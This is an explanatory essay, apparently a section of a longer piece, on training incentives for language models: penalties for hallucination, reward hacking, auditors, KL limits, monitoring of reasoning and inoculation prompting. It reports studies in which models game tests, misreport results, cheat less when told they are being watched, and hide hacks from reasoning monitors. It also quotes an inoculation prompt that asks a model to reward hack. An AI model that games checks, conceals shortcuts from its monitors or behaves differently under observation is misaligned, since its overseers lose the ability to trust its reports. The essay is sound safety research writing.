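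OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives results for two of the company's models on a set of factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The table shows what each model would score per 100 questions under different penalties for wrong answers.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Worth answering above | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
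|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | 50% | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | 75% | −56 | −201 |

A penalty of 0.05 points would be enough to put the more careful model first. But with a penalty of one point, even that model would have scored higher by abstaining throughout. These scores don't show how either model would respond to a penalty, because neither was told about one.

### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

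In a 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues stated the penalty for wrong answers and asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. When the penalty was one point, GPT-5 averaged 0.18 points per question if told the rule and 0.05 if not.

The experiment also included a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the remedy lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason not to use it. With a stated penalty of one point, it raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models showed the same pattern. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the remedy. Kalai and colleagues interpret these negative scores as overconfidence, but a model could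 also score badly because it ignores the threshold.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested these explanations separately on 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but reduced it by less than one percentage point. The models were mostly responding to the wording, though their abstention rate alone might have suggested that they were responding to the penalty.

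Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so they only had to compare two numbers, but they still barely responded to the threshold. These models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models are thought to have, and the four models in Kalai's experiment adjusted somewhat. Still, the results suggest that a high abstention rate doesn't prove that a penalty works.

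A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model, by estimating how likely each answer is to be right and withholding those that fall below the threshold. In Moon's tests, this guaranteed that a higher threshold never led to more answers, but the method depended on good estimates. When Moon calibrated the estimates on one collection of questions and used them on another, the method did worse at the 75% threshold than letting the model answer "I abstain".

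Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a more practical objection, that people rarely include a confidence threshold in their questions. The right threshold also depends on the subject, since a mistake about what an acronym stands for usually matters much less than one about how many people a lift can carry.

### Penalties during training

Developers can also put the penalty into the reward function. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier methods, one that uses a penalty of one point and another that trains a separate model for each penalty. A fixed penalty gives a model only one threshold, so a developer who wants a cautious medical assistant and a bolder quiz partner would need to train two models or make the threshold adjustable.

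Deposits don't deter a sender who believes a false report is true, and penalties for wrong answers have a similar weakness when used on models. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that such penalties give a model an incentive to abstain but don't ensure that it can estimate its chance of being right. Training can help more than a deposit would, because the model loses points over many thousands of questions and may learn to recognise the ones it tends to get wrong. But if nothing distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't, the penalty can only make it more or less cautious about all of them.

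Penalising wrong answers can also make a model stop answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) treats the choice to answer as a switch that is on with probability *a*. Training moves the switch by an amount proportional to *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the questions but only about 0.01 when it answers 1%. A model that starts by answering everything, mostly wrongly, loses points and learns to answer less. Once it hardly answers at all, training can do little to reverse the change.

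GRPO has the same problem. If a model answers only 1% of the time, about 92% of its groups of eight attempts will consist entirely of abstentions, which gives training no differences in reward to learn from. A bounty programme that sets its deposit too high can lower it and wait for hunters to return, but lowering the penalty may not get the model answering again, because it rarely produces the answers that the new rule would reward.

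A less extreme model might abstain because that is the easiest way to avoid losing points. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies models trained for legal reasoning, treats this strategic abstention as reward hacking. The trainers wanted models to admit ignorance, but abstentions can also be counted, and a model can abstain even when it knows the answer.

### Stronger tests and machine-checked answers

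Some bounty programmes require a working demonstration so that false claims are harder to pass off as real. The equivalent in training is a better test, such as running the model's code on inputs the model hasn't seen. Such tests cost far less than human triage, so developers can use many of them, but they are available mainly for programming, mathematics and short questions with known answers.

A test can be useful without catching every trick. Training eliminates a trick that passes less often than the model's honest attempts, so a stronger test only has to bring the trick's pass rate below theirs. Honest attempts at difficult tasks seldom pass, so those tasks need stricter tests than easy ones.

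The strictest tests are proof checkers such as Lean, which accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules. A model can't gain anything by writing a persuasive argument with a mistake in it. But someone has to translate the theorem into the checker's language, and if the translation is wrong, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The checker also doesn't measure whether people can understand or learn from the proof. Tests of programs leave out more, including how easy the code is to maintain and what it does in situations the visible tests don't cover, such as the combined features in *SpecBench*.

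Outside these fields, an automatic check may cover only the form of an answer. *Better Call Reward* includes a legal citation check that tests whether the volume, year and page number are possible for a known American series of court reports. A citation to an invented case can pass if its numbers are plausible, so the paper recommends the check at most as a quick filter before searching a database. The fake debugger output sent to curl also looked right to anyone who didn't check what it referred to.

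Developers can also train a second model, called an auditor, to look for cheating. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) tested this on flattery, needlessly long answers and attempts to game coding tests. An auditor trained on either flattery or length was fairly good at spotting the other, scoring 0.75 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. An auditor trained on coding and tested on either of the other two, or the reverse, scored only 0.55 to 0.62. Applying a system trained on flattery to coding reduced cheating there from 61.3% to 48.2%.

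The cheating itself spread more readily between kinds of task. Training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of flattery from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training did not reward flattery. A developer who relies on auditors may therefore need one for each kind of task, including those where the model has never had a chance to cheat.

### Limits on optimisation

A cap on submissions limits how much junk one hunter can send without making triage any more accurate. Training has a similar device, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective as

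score − *β* × KL divergence,

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. This also covers the remedy of cutting the reward, because halving every score has the same effect as doubling *β*. Without such a penalty, halving the scores would make no difference to GRPO, which looks only at how answers compare with one another.

If training reaches the best result for this objective, the probability of each answer becomes proportional to

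starting probability × exp(score / *β*),

so the penalty makes it expensive to favour answers that the starting model considered unlikely, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Take the earlier example with three possible answers, where a bad answer came up only 2% of the time but had the highest score. The formula gives these results.

| Strength of the penalty, *β* | Chance of the bad answer | Average acceptability |
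|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.555 |

A strong penalty gives up part of the possible improvement, and a weak one lets the bad answer dominate. The best setting here is around 0.03, but you can only find it by measuring acceptability, which the score was supposed to approximate. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" for this reason. The penalty only limits the damage from a faulty score, and the paper argues for correcting the score instead.

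Stopping training early is a simpler limit. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect on the true score in their experiments. Their formula for reinforcement learning suggests that stopping too early usually loses less than stopping too late. Training that stops at half the distance to the peak gets 85% of the maximum gain, while training that goes twice as far as the peak keeps only 61%. For best-of-*n* sampling, the corresponding figures are 75% and zero.

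Developers need a way to tell when the peak is near. *Better Call Reward* tracks the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over a moving window of recent answers, and treats a fall towards zero as a warning. This requires a measure of the true reward, at least for a sample of answers. The fall alone also isn't a good reason to stop, because when errors are normally distributed, the correlation among the highest-scoring answers falls even while their value is still rising.

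Gao's formula describes how well a model answers ordinary requests, and a limit may do much more harm when training is meant to teach new abilities. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* cites two large training efforts from 2025 that left out the KL penalty. The argument in one case was that a model should be free to move far from its starting point if that improves its reasoning. Both trained on problems where a rule could check the answer. It seems sensible to set loose limits where the test is good and tight ones where it is poor, but a model trained with loose limits on a badly written coding test has very little to restrain it.

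Even a well-chosen limit involves a trade-off. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that when a model is close to the best possible average on a KL-penalised score, making bad outputs rarer must lower that average. Most users would accept a slightly lower average in return for fewer very bad outputs. But an ordinary accuracy score doesn't show this trade-off, so developers have a reason to prefer the riskier model.

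### Penalising what a model writes

When curl asked senders whether they had used AI, three or four admitted it, and after that nobody else did. Google accidentally got a similar result. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google gives the result as an example of why it avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

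Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a run in which words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solutions with the characteristics of hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

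If these figures all count the same hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Someone searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, which might have increased during training anyway. Google analysed only one small run, which was not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

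curl's senders presumably knew they had used AI and chose not to say so. The model needn't have decided to hide anything. When two answers use the same shortcut and only one mentions it, the penalty gives the silent answer a higher score, and training makes silence more common. The penalty would also discourage the shortcut itself if the grader could recognise it without being told, but then there would be no need to penalise the reasoning.

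A model's reasoning may be incomplete even when it isn't penalised, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) shows. But when the reasoning does reveal cheating, it is useful evidence, and penalising it removes that evidence.

Penalising words is less risky when the words themselves are the problem. Mellum2's developers wanted the language model to answer without thinking aloud, so they reduced the reward for correct answers that contained expressions such as "wait" and "hmm". According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the average mathematics answer contained 0.6 of these expressions near the end of training, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The answers were also much shorter, so the model hadn't just replaced "hmm" with another word.

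Another visible sign is cheating in situations that are obviously tests. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in environments built to tempt models into cheating and found that it almost never cheated in most of them. In one where it did, adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

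Fable 5.2 still exploited a flawed grader in an ordinary programming benchmark and misreported numbers from its own code. peralice thought it did such things about as often as Claude Opus 5.5, although Opus 5.5 cheated roughly three times as often as Fable 5.2 in the tempting environments. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also doesn't show how Anthropic trained the model, but a developer that penalised only the cheating it could easily recognise might well produce a model with this pattern.

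### Telling the model that it may cheat

*Inoculation prompting* has no counterpart in bounties. During training, developers add an instruction that permits or requests the behaviour they don't want, then remove the instruction before anyone uses the model. One instruction tested in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) described the training run as partly a search for weak tests, then added, "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity". A bounty programme that invited junk reports would get more of them, and hunters would still remember the invitation after it was withdrawn.

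*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) suggests that instructing a model to cheat during training can reduce its cheating afterwards because training then has less to change. Suppose the untrained model cheats on 10% of tasks and the reward pushes it towards 90%. Ordinary training would raise its rate by 80 percentage points. If an instruction already gets the untrained model to cheat on 85%, training under that instruction has to add only 5 points. If that increase carries over in full when the instruction is removed, the model will cheat on 15% of tasks instead of 90%.

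If the explanation is right, instructions that bring out more of the bad behaviour before training should leave less of it after training, and Wichers and colleagues found this in their experiments. Developers can therefore choose an instruction by trying many on the model before training it, which takes little compute. The instruction shouldn't affect the good behaviour they are trying to teach, or the model may carry over less of that too.

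*Countdown-Code* (2026) measured the effect on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, doing arithmetic puzzles in which they could alter the test. When an instruction pointed out this loophole, both models used it nearly 100% of the time in training. When the researchers removed the instruction, the models almost stopped cheating. In Anthropic's study of learned cheating, giving models similar permission prevented much of the wider misconduct, though they still learned to cheat.

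This remedy limits what a model carries over from cheating in training but does not stop the cheating itself. A model that passes by altering the test presumably learns little about solving the puzzle, so developers still need good tests to make it more capable. Tan and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that a model may learn to show the unwanted behaviour only when something in the prompt triggers it. After training, a user who happened to write something similar to the training instruction might then bring the behaviour back.

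Tan and colleagues also found side effects they couldn't explain. Inoculating a model against answering in Spanish changed how strongly it learned to write in capital letters. Their experiments trained models on example answers rather than with reinforcement learning, so *Countdown-Code* is more relevant here.

Some instructions fail because the model won't follow them. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its prompts often didn't bring out the unwanted behaviour, possibly because the untrained model refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings of one prompt, and the one that worked best asked the model to play a villainous adviser. Developers who have already trained a model to refuse such requests may therefore find that model harder to inoculate.

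Changing a model's beliefs through further training doesn't seem to be an adequate substitute. *Shallow Beliefs* found that training on synthetic documents did not protect a model from the wider misconduct that can follow reward hacking. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, training on such documents did change how o3 behaved towards its grader, so the method can affect behaviour, but apparently not reliably enough for this purpose.

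*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a related method that tells the model how good the checking is. Training tasks carry a label describing their evaluation, so the model can learn how its behaviour should differ between weak and strong checks. Developers could then ask for the behaviour that suits a stronger check than they can carry out. This relies on the model extending the pattern correctly to a kind of checking that was never used in its training, and so far the evidence comes from two deliberately small experiments.
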